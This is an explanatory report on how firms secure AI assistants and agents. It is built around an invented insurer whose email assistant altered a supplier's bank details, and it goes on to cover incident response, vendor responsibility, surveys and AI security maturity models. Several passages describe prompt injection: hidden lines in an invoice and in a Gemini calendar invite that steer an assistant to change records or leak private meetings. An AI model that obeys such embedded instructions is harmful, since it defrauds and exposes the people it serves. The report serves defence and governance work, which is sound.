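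Firms mostly rely on limits of this sort. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent products on the market as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set what the agent can reach, 15 ask a person to approve actions as they happen, and 14 let users write rules for it. None of the 21 used the defences that researchers study most, such as labelling each piece of text by how much to trust it. People who receive too many approval requests are known to stop reading them. Aldermoor would do better to require approval for changes to bank details and let the assistant draft replies without it.

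Aldermoor's red team could have sent the email assistant twenty messages with hidden instructions, as it had done with attachments on the claims desk. The team should also test for ordinary accidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected reports of 253 incidents with AI agents, first published between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that did harm outside a test or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task asked but missed a hazard, such as a test program that shared a database with the live website.

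To test the reported causes, researchers rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline, each with a matching version that lacked only the supposed cause. Agents running on five current models repeated the mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, and in at most 1% of runs when the cause was absent. For all five models, harm was more frequent in the incidents without an attacker than in those with prompt injection. Public reports probably exaggerate the share of accidents, because a firm notices a deleted database at once but may never notice a copied mailbox. Still, a filter that searches for malicious instructions won't detect accidents. Asking the user to confirm the action prevented harm in the rebuilt incidents, but offline runs can't test whether an employee with many requests to approve would check each one carefully.

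The team that investigates on Wednesday needs to know that the assistant made the change and which email prompted it. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts from universities and companies what to record when someone compromises an agent. Their suggestions include the message history, the tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and how much freedom it had to act. The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months, but does not list such details. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attack planted gradually may go unrecognised for six months. Keeping everything for longer has a drawback, because these logs would hold the contents of Aldermoor's mail.

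A phone call exposed the fraud without help from any AI control. Barracuda's advice includes requiring human approval for payments and supplier changes, a check accountants used against forged letters long before email assistants existed.

Once someone has switched off the assistant, the security officer restores the garage's bank details and searches other mailboxes for the same hidden line. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends written instructions for such incidents, covering leaked passwords, poisoned documents, earlier model versions and unsafe memories. Unsafe memories are easy to overlook, but if the assistant has stored the garage's "new bank" as a fact, it may make the same change again after staff have corrected the database.

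Gekker and colleagues divide the remaining work by role. The deployer disconnects the tool and contacts its provider, which may need to retrain the model, return to an earlier version or restrict what the agent can do. Pellworth can also check whether the same text reached its other customers, which Aldermoor cannot do.

The legal team then decides who else must be told. It starts with the bank, the police and the garage, which doesn't yet know that an intruder has access to its mailbox. If the assistant exposed personal data, European and British data protection law generally gives Aldermoor 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell the regulator. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents adds little here. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and that the EU has deferred the main requirements for those systems to December 2027 and August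 2028. An assistant that summarises invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

### Hosting a model, renting one and buying software with AI inside

How much a deployer can do for itself to defend an AI system depends on how it obtains the system. Aldermoor could withdraw the assistant's permissions on Wednesday, but only Pellworth could change how the assistant treats hidden text.

| Task | Firm runs a model on its own servers | Firm rents a model through a cloud service | Firm buys software with AI inside |
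|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights | Firm | Cloud provider or developer | Software provider or its suppliers |
| Update the model | Firm | Developer issues versions; firm can often choose when to switch | Software provider, perhaps without notice |
| Decide what the system can read and do | Firm | Firm | Firm, within the settings on offer |
| Filter what goes in and comes out | Firm | Both | Mostly the software provider |
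| Keep logs | Firm | Both | Software provider; firm sees what the contract allows |
| Switch the system off | Firm | Firm | Firm, if the product allows it |

Running a model in-house gives the firm the most control and the most work. It has to guard the weights, apply every fix and watch for flaws announced by the model's original developer. Aldermoor's claims assistant belongs in the middle column, because the insurer rents the model and decides what surrounds it. The email assistant belongs in the last column, where the firm has the least work and the least visibility.

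When firms rent AI systems, people can disagree about whether something is a flaw. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes two findings about Google's AI. In the first, a calendar invitation with hidden instructions made the Gemini assistant copy a user's private meetings into a new event that the attacker could often read. That weakness was in the product and has since been fixed. In the second, the security company XM Cyber showed that an intruder with minimal permissions on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running AI systems, could take over a more powerful account that the service itself uses, and might then read chat sessions and stored files. Google said the service was "working as intended", so its customers have to review who holds those minimal permissions themselves.

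Ordinary cloud services at least publish how responsibility for security is divided between provider and customer. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) argues that companies building AI products often leave security to the model, through vague instructions, or to users who can't judge the risk. If Pellworth's only defence is a sentence telling its assistant to ignore suspicious requests, then Aldermoor's permissions are, without its knowledge, the only dependable protection.

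*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European body ETSI, sets out 13 principles that run from design to disposal and indicates who is primarily responsible for each. arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary for software engineers, lists the roles as developers, system operators and data custodians, who control the data. ETSI allows one organisation to hold several roles, and a firm that runs and adapts its own model might hold all three. Roles are harder to assign for the bought assistant because Pellworth runs the servers while Aldermoor controls the permissions, so both could be considered the operator. Before there is an incident, Aldermoor's contract needs to settle which duties belong to each firm.

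If a firm and its vendor have not agreed beforehand who is responsible for what, they have to argue about it during the emergency. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical electricity operator whose AI assistant, bought from a vendor, gives plausible but unsafe advice after an attacker tampers with its documents. Recovery is slow in this scenario partly because it is unclear whether the vendor or the operator is responsible.

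### Who should own the job

Inside the firm, the security chief, the technology function and a dedicated AI officer each have a claim to be in charge.

The security chief's claim rests on handling incidents. The email to the accounts department was an intruder's fraud, and the security team already answers alerts at night, preserves evidence and knows whom to call. But that team looks for intruders, and most of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues collected did not involve an intruder. The team also tends to hear about a new tool after somebody has bought it.

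*AGL-1* (2026) argues that AI governance should move from policy, risk and compliance staff to the technology function, because the controls are technical and have to operate all the time. Unless someone is responsible for access to models, the documents they retrieve, their memory, their logs and the actions agents may take, a firm may deploy AI faster than it can govern it. At Aldermoor, this would have put competent people in charge of permissions. The drawback is that the people who launch systems would also decide when to stop them.

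*Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (2025) suggests appointing a chief AI officer, separate from the heads of data, technology and security, to oversee strategy, compliance and risk together. One person would then know about the claims assistant, the email assistant and any AI tools marketing has bought. In a mid-sized insurer, though, this officer might have no staff on call and no authority over the supplier database. Heads of data may also have explicit security duties under ETSI's data custodian role, as AI News interprets it, including checking that a system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

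None of these arguments is backed by a comparison of firms that made different choices. Splitting the job seems most workable for a firm of Aldermoor's size. The head of accounts would own the email assistant and be accountable for its use, the technology function would keep the inventory and grant permissions, and the security chief could switch off any AI system without asking. Whatever the job titles, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists decisions that need an owner, including who approves new tools and who reviews model updates. At Aldermoor, nobody had approved the email assistant or reviewed its model updates.

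Regulation limits some firms' choices. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a bank required a human to take part in every AI system's work, and a defence company's choice of computing infrastructure depended on export rules. Companies without such regulation were writing their rules while staff were already using the tools, and one participant described the outside world as a "Wild West".

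### What practitioners have told researchers since 2020

Before email assistants of this kind existed, Microsoft researchers put similar questions to 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). At each they interviewed a developer of machine-learning models and someone responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to protect their models. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, apparently by counting three government bodies without usable answers.) Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. The sample included ten cybersecurity organisations and no start-ups, so firms in general were probably less prepared.

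The interviewees also chose the attack that would hurt them most. Data poisoning came first with ten votes, and nobody chose an attack through the machine-learning supply chain. Prompt injection, a term that dates only from 2022, was not on the list. One respondent who rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms, which is roughly what Aldermoor's head of accounts assumed about Pellworth.

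Two larger surveys followed. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) collected anonymous answers from 139 practitioners, recruited through their own contacts and online communities. About 17% said that someone had got round their AI system, but only five people described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of those five described errors in self-driving cars and doubted that the errors were deliberate. Organisations had more protective measures in place if they had experienced an incident, expected one or had used models in production for longer. Company size made no significant difference. Firms may add protection after an incident, but a single survey can't show which came first, and firms with more safeguards may also notice more incidents.

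*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners from April to July 2023 about what outsiders can access, though 70 of the responses were incomplete. Outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6% of cases and send inputs to the model in 39.5%. Almost half of the respondents took another organisation's model and trained it further, so an attacker could tamper with the model before they received it. The paper concludes that academic research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. The survey excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. That was sensible for a study of people who build models, but it left out firms like Aldermoor, where any stranger can send the model an input by email.

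The most recent comparison is much smaller. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni board. They separately had Carnegie Mellon University students try a hacking exercise on data poisoning. Professionals with a security education were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while an education in machine learning made no significant difference. With 12 people and six such comparisons, the security result could easily be due to chance, and the study is weak evidence about industry as a whole.

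None of the later studies repeated the 2020 question about tools, so they don't show whether fewer firms lack them. They also leave out much of what firms now have to manage, because the 2022 and 2023 surveys covered people who build or study models, and Aldermoor's head of accounts does neither. Firms can now get guidance from ETSI's standard and from advice on AI agents that six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published in May 2026. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) introduces that advice. According to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the agencies advise starting with lower-risk tasks and name reduced accountability as a risk. For example, the supplier database's log has the clerk's name against a change she never made.

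Other gaps have lasted since 2020, when Siva Kumar and colleagues called for playbooks and forensic methods for attacks on machine learning. Six years later, Pustozerova and colleagues found no security reporting standard for AI agents. They also observe that attackers still mostly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and supply-chain break-ins to elaborate attacks on models. In 2020, a security analyst had similarly told Siva Kumar's team at Microsoft that phishing and malware were the top threats and that attacks on machine learning were "futuristic". The main email in Barracuda's October 2026 research combined phishing with an attack on an AI assistant. It carried a password-protected attachment for the employee and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarised the inbox.

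## What do AI security maturity models measure, and how is a level assigned?

After the invoice fraud, Aldermoor's board could use a maturity model, which assigns levels, to find the weakest parts of the firm's AI security and decide what to improve first. *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), from Cycode, which sells security tools to software developers, lists five independent models that appeared between August 2025 and June 2026. The models differ in what they cover and how they assign levels, so a firm could be at level 4 on one and level 2 on another at the same time.

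### Twelve categories and five levels

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body best known for its guidance on cloud computing, published its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* in May 2026. The model covers a firm's whole programme for securing the AI it uses. CSA's chief analyst, Rich Mogull, based it on a model he had designed earlier for cloud security. For assessing whether a single system is secure, such as Aldermoor's claims assistant, CSA has a separate catalogue of controls and a matching questionnaire.

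The model assumes that the firm already has ordinary defences, and it does not measure how well the security team uses AI. It also leaves out attackers who use AI, which CSA covers in separate research, as Mogull explains in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026). A firm could therefore reach a high level and still be fooled by a cloned voice on the phone.

CSA divides the work into twelve categories in three domains.

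| Domain | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Governance | Policies, approval of AI uses, the register of AI systems |
| Foundational | Organisation management | Technical enforcement of policy, discovery of AI in use |
| Foundational | Identity and access | Accounts and permissions of people and AI agents |
| Foundational | Security monitoring | Logs of prompts, answers and agents' actions; alerts |
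| Structural | Infrastructure | Servers and networks that run AI |
| Structural | Model security | Choice, approval and integrity of models |
| Structural | Application security | Standing instructions, filters, limits on tools |
| Structural | Data security | Training data, retrieved documents, leaks in answers |
| Procedural | Risk and provider assessment | Review of suppliers, models and projects |
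| Procedural | Development and supply chain | Coding assistants, AI components in software |
| Procedural | Privacy, compliance and audit | Legal duties, audit evidence, licensing |
| Procedural | Incident response | Plans for prompt injection, hijacked agents and leaks |

The five levels are Initial, Repeatable, Defined, Capable and Efficient. They come from the Capability Maturity Model, an older scale for rating how well organisations develop software. At level 1 a firm has no AI-specific defences, so CSA sets no objectives there. From level 2 up, each category has one to three control objectives per level, so a category has 4 to 12 objectives and the whole model has 48 to 144.

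A control objective is a short, checkable statement of what a firm at a given level has achieved. CSA chose objectives that help an assessor tell one level from the next, and these are not always the most important safeguards. For example, one indicator of level 2 is that staff reconcile records across three sources by hand. This shows that the firm has a routine, but CSA leaves it out of its catalogue of controls because no firm should settle for it.

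Each objective also has a label showing which types of deployment it applies to: models on the firm's own servers, models on a cloud provider's managed service, and models that the firm accesses directly through a developer or within purchased software. A firm that only buys software can skip objectives that apply only to the other types. This is sensible for planning, but two firms at level 3 for infrastructure may have met different objectives.

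To check an objective, an assessor looks at logs, system settings, register entries, dashboards, training records or records of decisions. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) marks which objectives software can check and which need a person. Its control catalogue comes with more detailed instructions for auditors. Under CSA's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, for example, an auditor examines how the firm tracks employees' use of cloud-based AI tools, and whether reviews in the past 12 months led to any change in policy. Even with such evidence, CSA treats a firm that meets an objective as only probably at or near the corresponding level.

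CSA also suggests starting with a quick version, in which a firm rates itself in all twelve categories in 30 minutes. That allows two and a half minutes per category, which leaves little time to check evidence such as logs.

### One category from level 2 to level 5

Identity and access is the category that matters most for Aldermoor's fraud, because the email assistant could edit a field it had no reason to change. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, covers the same subject in one question of its maturity model. Its scores of 2 to 5 roughly match CSA's levels 2 to 5. The descriptions below are condensed from SANS's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), and the evidence listed is what Aldermoor might produce.

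| Score | AI agents' access to systems | Evidence Aldermoor might show |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Agents share the credentials of people or other software, without limits | None |
| 2 | Some agents have their own credentials; limits are inconsistent | A separate account for the claims assistant |
| 3 | Every agent has its own identity, limited access and a named human owner | A register that names the head of accounts as the email assistant's owner, and settings that match it |
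| 4 | A formal process replaces credentials automatically and retires old agents | Logs of replaced credentials and closed accounts |
| 5 | Agents get permissions only when a task needs them, depending on context | Records of each permission granted and withdrawn |

Aldermoor starts at the lowest score because its email assistant works under a clerk's login and its claims assistant shares an account with other software. At score 2, the claims assistant might have its own account while nothing changed in the accounts department. At score 3, the log would show that the email assistant entered the new bank details. Limits on the assistant's access could also have blocked the change, but only if the administrator had separated bank details from the phone numbers and addresses it was meant to update.

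Moving from score 3 to score 4 would have made no difference to this fraud. Replacing credentials regularly stops a thief who has stolen an old password, but the hidden line in the invoice worked through access that the assistant legitimately had. Score 5 might have helped again, since the assistant doesn't need permission to edit the supplier database to summarise an invoice. Each one-point increase in score therefore doesn't add the same amount of protection, and some may add none against a particular attack.

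### SANS, OWASP and an academic forerunner

*SANS AI Security Maturity Model™ eBook* (Cochran, 2026) divides AI security into three pillars: Protect (securing AI systems), Utilize (using AI for defence, which CSA leaves out) and Govern (policy and oversight). The online questionnaire has five questions on each pillar and takes about ten minutes. By default, Protect and Govern each make up 35% of the result and Utilize 30%, but the weights vary by industry. In education and research, Govern makes up 45%.

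A firm's overall stage can then be at most one above its Govern pillar and at most one above its lowest pillar. If all pillars are scored on the same scale, the Govern cap is redundant, because the lowest pillar is never higher than Govern.

A firm whose security team uses no AI might score 4 on Protect, 4 on Govern and 1 on Utilize. Its weighted score is 0.35 × 4 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.30 × 1 = 3.1, but the cap lowers it to stage 2. The same firm could be near level 4 on CSA's model, which doesn't count the security team's own use of AI. Its AI systems would be equally hard to break into whichever model it used.

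SANS says a firm should score at most 2 for a practice that it can describe but can't support with a document, policy or metric. But the person who fills in the questionnaire applies that limit to their own answers, so an optimistic security chief can still choose 3.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes free guidance on software security, released its AI Maturity Assessment in August 2025. *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment*, by the security vendor Tripwire, lists eight domains: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. The assessment covers much more than security, including fairness and transparency, so a firm can raise its result by testing its models for bias. Tripwire warns that no single team can carry out the assessment and that many firms underestimate the time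 it takes.

SecurityCareers.help's *Building Trustworthy AI* explains that OWASP assessors answer yes-or-no questions for each practice, and a firm reaches a level only if every answer up to and including that level is yes. Levels run from 0 to 3, with a plus for a firm that also meets some of the criteria for the next level. If Aldermoor meets every criterion at levels 1 and 3 of a practice but misses one at level 2, it gets 1+. An assessor following CSA's looser wording would probably give it a higher level.

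Firms can apply the OWASP assessment in a light or a detailed form. In the light form, assessors rely on interviews and documents. In the detailed form, they look for proof, such as training records and model evaluation reports, that staff do what the documents describe.

*MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023), a less well-known academic forerunner of all three models, proposed a maturity model for organisations that build machine-learning software. It assigns 19 security practices to nine phases of development, from setting requirements to monitoring the finished model. The practices come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them. Each practice has three levels. In model hardening, which means training a model to withstand manipulated inputs, a firm reaches level 1 when its efforts are unsystematic, level 2 when it hardens every model in a standard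 way, and level 3 when hardening is part of training by design.

This was a short workshop paper, and its questionnaire had not yet been tested with companies. The proposal was also of little use to a firm like Aldermoor, which trains no models. Its most lasting idea was probably that each organisation should set its own target for each practice, which CSA and SANS also recommend.

| Model | What it covers | Scale | Who assigns the level | Evidence |
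|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA (2026) | Security programme for the AI a firm uses | 1 to 5 in 12 categories | The firm, or CSA's analysts for paying members | Records for each objective; little or none in the quick version |
| SANS (2026) | Securing AI, using AI for defence, governance | Stage 1 to 5 overall | The firm | Documents for any score above 2, on trust |
| OWASP (2025) | Trustworthy AI, including security, privacy and fairness | 0 to 3, with a plus | The firm or an auditor | Interviews and documents; proof of practice in the detailed form |
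| MLSMM (2023) | Development of machine-learning software | 1 to 3 in 19 practices | The firm, by questionnaire | Answers to the questionnaire |

### From twelve levels to one number

A board that receives a level for each of twelve categories will want a single overall level. Suppose an assessor has rated Aldermoor and a competitor, Thornleigh, also an invented insurer, in every CSA category. Aldermoor has good documents, and it scores well on infrastructure partly because it runs no models itself and so has fewer objectives to meet. Thornleigh has thin paperwork but has worked hard on the four categories that determine what effect text from outsiders can have. In the weighted mean, those four categories count three times as much as the others.

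| Category | Weight | Aldermoor | Thornleigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Organisation management | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Identity and access | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Security monitoring | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Model security | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Application security | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Data security | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk and provider assessment | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Development and supply chain | 1 | 4 | 2 |
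| Privacy, compliance and audit | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Incident response | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Mean** | | **2.67** | **2.33** |
| **Minimum** | | **1** | **2** |
| **Risk-weighted mean** | | **2.40** | **2.60** |

Aldermoor scores higher on the plain mean, and Thornleigh scores higher on the other two summaries. If the assessor rounds the means down, both firms are at level 2, but rounding to the nearest level puts Aldermoor at 3 and Thornleigh at 2.

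The weighted result depends on how much the four categories count, which the maturity levels don't determine. If they count double instead of triple, the firms tie at 2.5. Aldermoor leads at any lower weight, and Thornleigh leads at any higher one. CSA regards most of the model as aspirational for a firm whose governance and identity controls don't work. That is a reason to give identity more weight, but it doesn't justify a weight of three in particular.

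Another problem with a plain mean is that it treats every step between levels as equal, although CSA notes that the gap between levels 4 and 5 is often steep. If going from nothing to a basic routine (level 1 to level 2) is worth four points and each later step is worth one, Thornleigh beats Aldermoor by 52 points to 50, with every category weighted equally and both firms' levels unchanged.

Taking the minimum avoids these choices, but it ignores every score except the lowest. A firm at level 5 in eleven categories and level 1 in compliance would rank below a firm at level 2 in all twelve. Attackers look for weak points, which is a reason to use the minimum, but poor audit records don't give them access.

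Vendors still use the plain mean. JetStream Security's online assessment averages the questions in each domain and then averages the domains. JetStream argues that weak domains pull the overall score down meaningfully, but with twelve equally weighted categories, a drop from level 4 to level 1 in one lowers the mean by only a quarter of a level. JetStream also leaves unanswered questions out of the average. A firm that scores 80% on each of four questions and 0% on a fifth gets 64% for the domain, but 80% if it leaves the fifth blank.

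The SANS caps are a compromise between taking the mean and taking the minimum. They stop two good pillar scores from masking a very poor one, but each pillar score is an average of five questions, so good answers can still mask a very poor one within a pillar.

In June 2026 OWASP launched a second model, which has no overall score. According to Cycode, it crosses nine tiers of AI adoption with five levels of governance, and marks some of the 45 combinations as too dangerous to deploy unless governance is at level 3 or above. Aldermoor would look up its claims assistant and its email assistant separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that the launch included advice to find the most advanced agents in use, start with the riskiest, and either improve the controls or restrict the agent. This produces a list of systems to fix, which is more useful to Aldermoor than a score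 of 2.67. A firm needs to know which agents it has, though, and Cycode notes that OWASP expects finding them to take several quarters.

### Using a level as a benchmark

CSA's model gives Aldermoor's board little basis for judging whether 2.67 is a good score for an insurer. Firms may replace CSA's objectives with their own, provided the substitutes represent the same level of maturity. IANS, a research firm that helped develop the parent model, gives a similar rule for cloud security in *Intro to the Cloud Security Maturity Model 2.0* (2025), under which a firm must be able to reasonably defend its substitute. Substitution makes the model easier to use inside a firm, but two firms that both report level 3 may have passed different tests.

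The objectives were also new when CSA published them and had not yet gone through public review, whereas the cloud model's objectives were publicly reviewed before the final version. *From Cloud to AI* (Martin, 2026) reports that the AI model drew more than 600 comments from 60 reviewers, but Mogull explains that those comments concerned its structure. CSA expected to revise the objectives as firms reported which were unclear, too strict or too lax. A firm that scored itself in May 2026 and again after a revision could therefore move up or down a level without changing its defences.

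Most assessments are also self-run, and Cycode argues that this is a bigger problem for AI than for other areas because a firm must first score how much of its own AI it can see. Before the fraud, Aldermoor believed that its list of AI systems was complete, which would have earned it a 3 on SANS's question about inventories. Then it found the email assistant. A list that covers only approved tools scores 2, so this discovery lowered Aldermoor's score, while a rival that never looked for unlisted tools would keep its 3.

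Cycode proposes that a firm should claim a level only if a named person can produce the proof within one business day, and otherwise leave the cell blank. Cycode sells software that produces such proof, but the rule works just as well with a spreadsheet and a folder of screenshots, and it shows which answers rest on memory. It doesn't reveal tools the firm doesn't know about, because Aldermoor could have produced its incomplete list in a minute.

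Outside assessors would help more. SecurityBrief UK reports that the CMMI Institute, whose rating system descends from the original Capability Maturity Model, launched an AI maturity model with formal appraisals and certified lead appraisers. Formal appraisal is unusual among these models, though this one covers AI governance generally. ISACA's *CMMI AIM Provides Path for Responsible AI Integration* presents it as a way for organisations to put their AI principles into daily practice. Auditors also certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but a certificate does not give a firm a level in CSA's model.

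CSA calls its levels qualitative and advises most firms not to aim for level 5 in most categories, because the cost is high and the reduction in risk is often small. It suggests levels 3 to 4 in the foundational and structural categories for many enterprises, and levels 2 to 3 as a starting point for smaller firms. Cochran's targets range from stage 2, for firms that barely use AI, to stage 5, for firms that want to compete on AI security. A league table could therefore rank a firm that overspent to reach level 4 above one that made a sound decision to stay at level 2.

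In announcing its model, SANS Institute (2026) stated that a 30-person company with evidence for stage 2 is in a stronger security position than a large enterprise that claims stage 3 without any. The evidence makes the small company's score more believable, but it does not show that the company is better protected, since the enterprise may have good undocumented controls. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey in which security chiefs with mature programmes saw less risk. This does not settle whether their organisations were better protected, because the same people judged both maturity and risk.

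The models can fairly be defended as planning tools. Mogull told Martin that he wanted a usable tool, not just interesting research. Cochran wrote for security chiefs who had read the international standards and still didn't know what to do in practice. Substitutes and flexible targets are strengths in a planning tool. Aldermoor can see from its twelve levels that it should start with identity and supplier assessment, and it would reach the same conclusion if an assessor moved half of the other levels up or down by one. It can also compare its levels with those from a year earlier, as long as it keeps the same objectives and notes any systems it has discovered in between.

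This reply is persuasive for firms that use the models as intended. But some of the same organisations also sell comparisons between firms. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Enterprise Membership* offers "strategic benchmarking", with an initial assessment and regular reviews by CSA's analysts. Much of this seems to track a single firm's progress. If the same analysts assess many members in the same way, they could eventually compare firms more fairly than any self-run questionnaire, but CSA does not appear to have published any scores.

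The closest thing to a public pool of self-ratings comes from the parent model. IANS's *The Foundation of Cloud Security Maturity* (2025) analyses a self-diagnostic survey of more than 100 respondents and lets readers see how their peers rated themselves. It covers only cloud security, and every respondent chose to take part.

For its *2025 AI Cyber Benchmark* (2025), the consulting firm Wavestone assessed the AI security of more than 20 large organisations under five headings from a widely used American cybersecurity framework: govern, identify, protect, detect and respond. It found that 87% had set up some governance for trustworthy AI and 64% had a security policy for AI, but only 7% had measures to detect and block malicious prompts. It also found that 64% had a process for testing AI systems, mostly with basic manual attacks, while 7% ran automated tests tailored to AI.

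These percentages are imprecise because each 7% stands for only one or two organisations. One firm in 14 or 15 rounds to 7%, as do two in 27 to 30, but no whole number of firms out of 20 to 26 does. Even if Wavestone had picked 28 firms at random and two of them made up the 7%, the true share among all large organisations could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to nearly a quarter. The panel was probably not random, since Wavestone's comments on it refer to "our clients". It also combined firms that only use AI with firms that build their own models, and Wavestone recommends different defences for the two groups.

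The larger differences are more reliable. Wavestone found that 71% of the organisations collected logs from their AI applications, while 13% sent them to the security team to trigger alerts. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to the panel's small size, at least among firms like those in it. Aldermoor, which had a complete log of the change to the garage's bank details but no alert, would have been in the majority.

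## What do surveys say about how prepared firms are?

Headline figures from surveys of hundreds or thousands of respondents vary even more than those from Wavestone's panel of 20-odd organisations, although larger samples should give steadier results. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations have a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. In PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), half of security leaders name attacks on AI systems among their biggest gaps in preparedness. The consulting firm Accenture rated only one in ten large companies as ready in 2025. Figures in the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official survey by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, imply that about 7% of all businesses have security practices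 for AI.

All four figures can be right, because the organisers asked different people different questions and divided the answers by different totals.

| Survey | Who answered | How the organisers found them | What they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, August to October 2025 | 804 people in 92 countries, mostly senior executives | Apparently in part through security associations | Whether the organisation has "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them" | 64% yes |
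| PwC, May to July 2026 | Security leaders among 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries | Invited executives | Which cyber threats the organisation is least prepared for | 50% put attacks on AI systems in their top five |
| Accenture, 2025 | 2,286 executives at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more | Invited executives | Several questions, which Accenture combined into a rating | 10% in the top category |
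| DSIT, August to December 2025 | The person most responsible for cyber security at 2,112 UK businesses | Random draw from a business database | Whether the business has "specific cyber security practices or processes in place to manage the risks" of using AI | 24% yes, among the 31% that use, are adopting or are considering AI |

The Forum and DSIT asked the most similar questions, at about the same time, but their results differ by 57 percentage points if DSIT's is expressed as a share of all businesses.

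### A percentage of which firms?

In DSIT's survey, 21% of UK businesses had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering them. DSIT asked only these 31% about security practices, and 24% of them reported having such practices. That is about 7% of all UK businesses.

Many of the other 93% have no AI system to secure, so it would be wrong to call the whole group unprepared. In the first question, 45% of businesses called AI irrelevant to them and 19% said they might adopt it but had no plans to.

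The 24% is a better guide to firms with something to protect, but it includes firms that are only considering AI. The share among firms that had already adopted AI could be higher or lower. On the most favourable reading of DSIT's figures, in which every business with security practices had also adopted AI, about 35% of adopters (7.4% out of 21%) would have such practices, which is still far below 64%.

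Some businesses may also have misjudged their own AI use. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that staff at nearly all the Australian infrastructure operators they studied used AI tools without approval. A business owner who doesn't know about such use will tell DSIT that AI is irrelevant, so DSIT won't ask the business about security. In that case, the true share of AI-using firms with security practices would be lower than the survey suggests.

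### Large companies and small ones

DSIT weights its survey responses to match the UK's 1.4 million businesses with employees, 81% of which have fewer than ten. An average for all businesses therefore mostly describes very small firms, which matters when interpreting the figure for formal reviews of security risks from immediate suppliers.

| Size of business | Share that reviews the risks from immediate suppliers |
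|---|---|
| Micro (1 to 9 employees) | 12% |
| Small (10 to 49) | 22% |
| Medium (50 to 249) | 30% |
| Large (250 or more) | 48% |
| All businesses, weighted to the UK population | 15% |

The same answers would have given 28% if DSIT had counted each firm size equally, and 48% if it had surveyed only large firms. Large firms are also more likely than businesses overall to have adopted AI (45% against 21%) and to give security a lot of weight when buying software (69% against 22%). The Forum asked a different question, but the 69% suggests that a 64% result would not be surprising among large UK firms.

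Most of PwC's and Accenture's respondents work for companies much bigger than DSIT's minimum for a large business. In PwC's sample, 36% come from companies with revenue of at least $5 billion and a fifth work in financial services, though these groups overlap. Finance businesses are unusually careful in DSIT's results, where 54% of finance and insurance businesses have a board member responsible for cyber security, compared with 31% of businesses overall.

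Company size can't explain Accenture's result, however. Its survey covered some of the largest companies in any of these surveys, yet it gave the lowest rating of preparedness. This is probably because a company had to do many things well to count as ready.

### Rankings, hurdles and answer options

Accenture scored each company's security strategy and technical capabilities rather than asking executives whether they were ready. It then sorted the companies into groups, with 10% in the top one. That share depends heavily on where the consultants set the cutoff.

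In DSIT's survey, the share of UK businesses that count as prepared depends heavily on the threshold used. The report compares businesses with ten areas of government security advice. It found that 94% had taken a key action in at least one area, 41% in at least five and 3% in all ten. Among large businesses, 90% had acted in at least five areas and 30% in all ten.

PwC's data on protecting information follow the same pattern. Rules for classifying data are fully in place at 49% of organisations and tools that stop data leaking out at 48%, but only 5% have fully introduced all seven measures on PwC's list. Neither the 49% nor the 5% is a better measure of preparedness, because the first covers a single control and the second counts only firms that have every measure on a list PwC chose.

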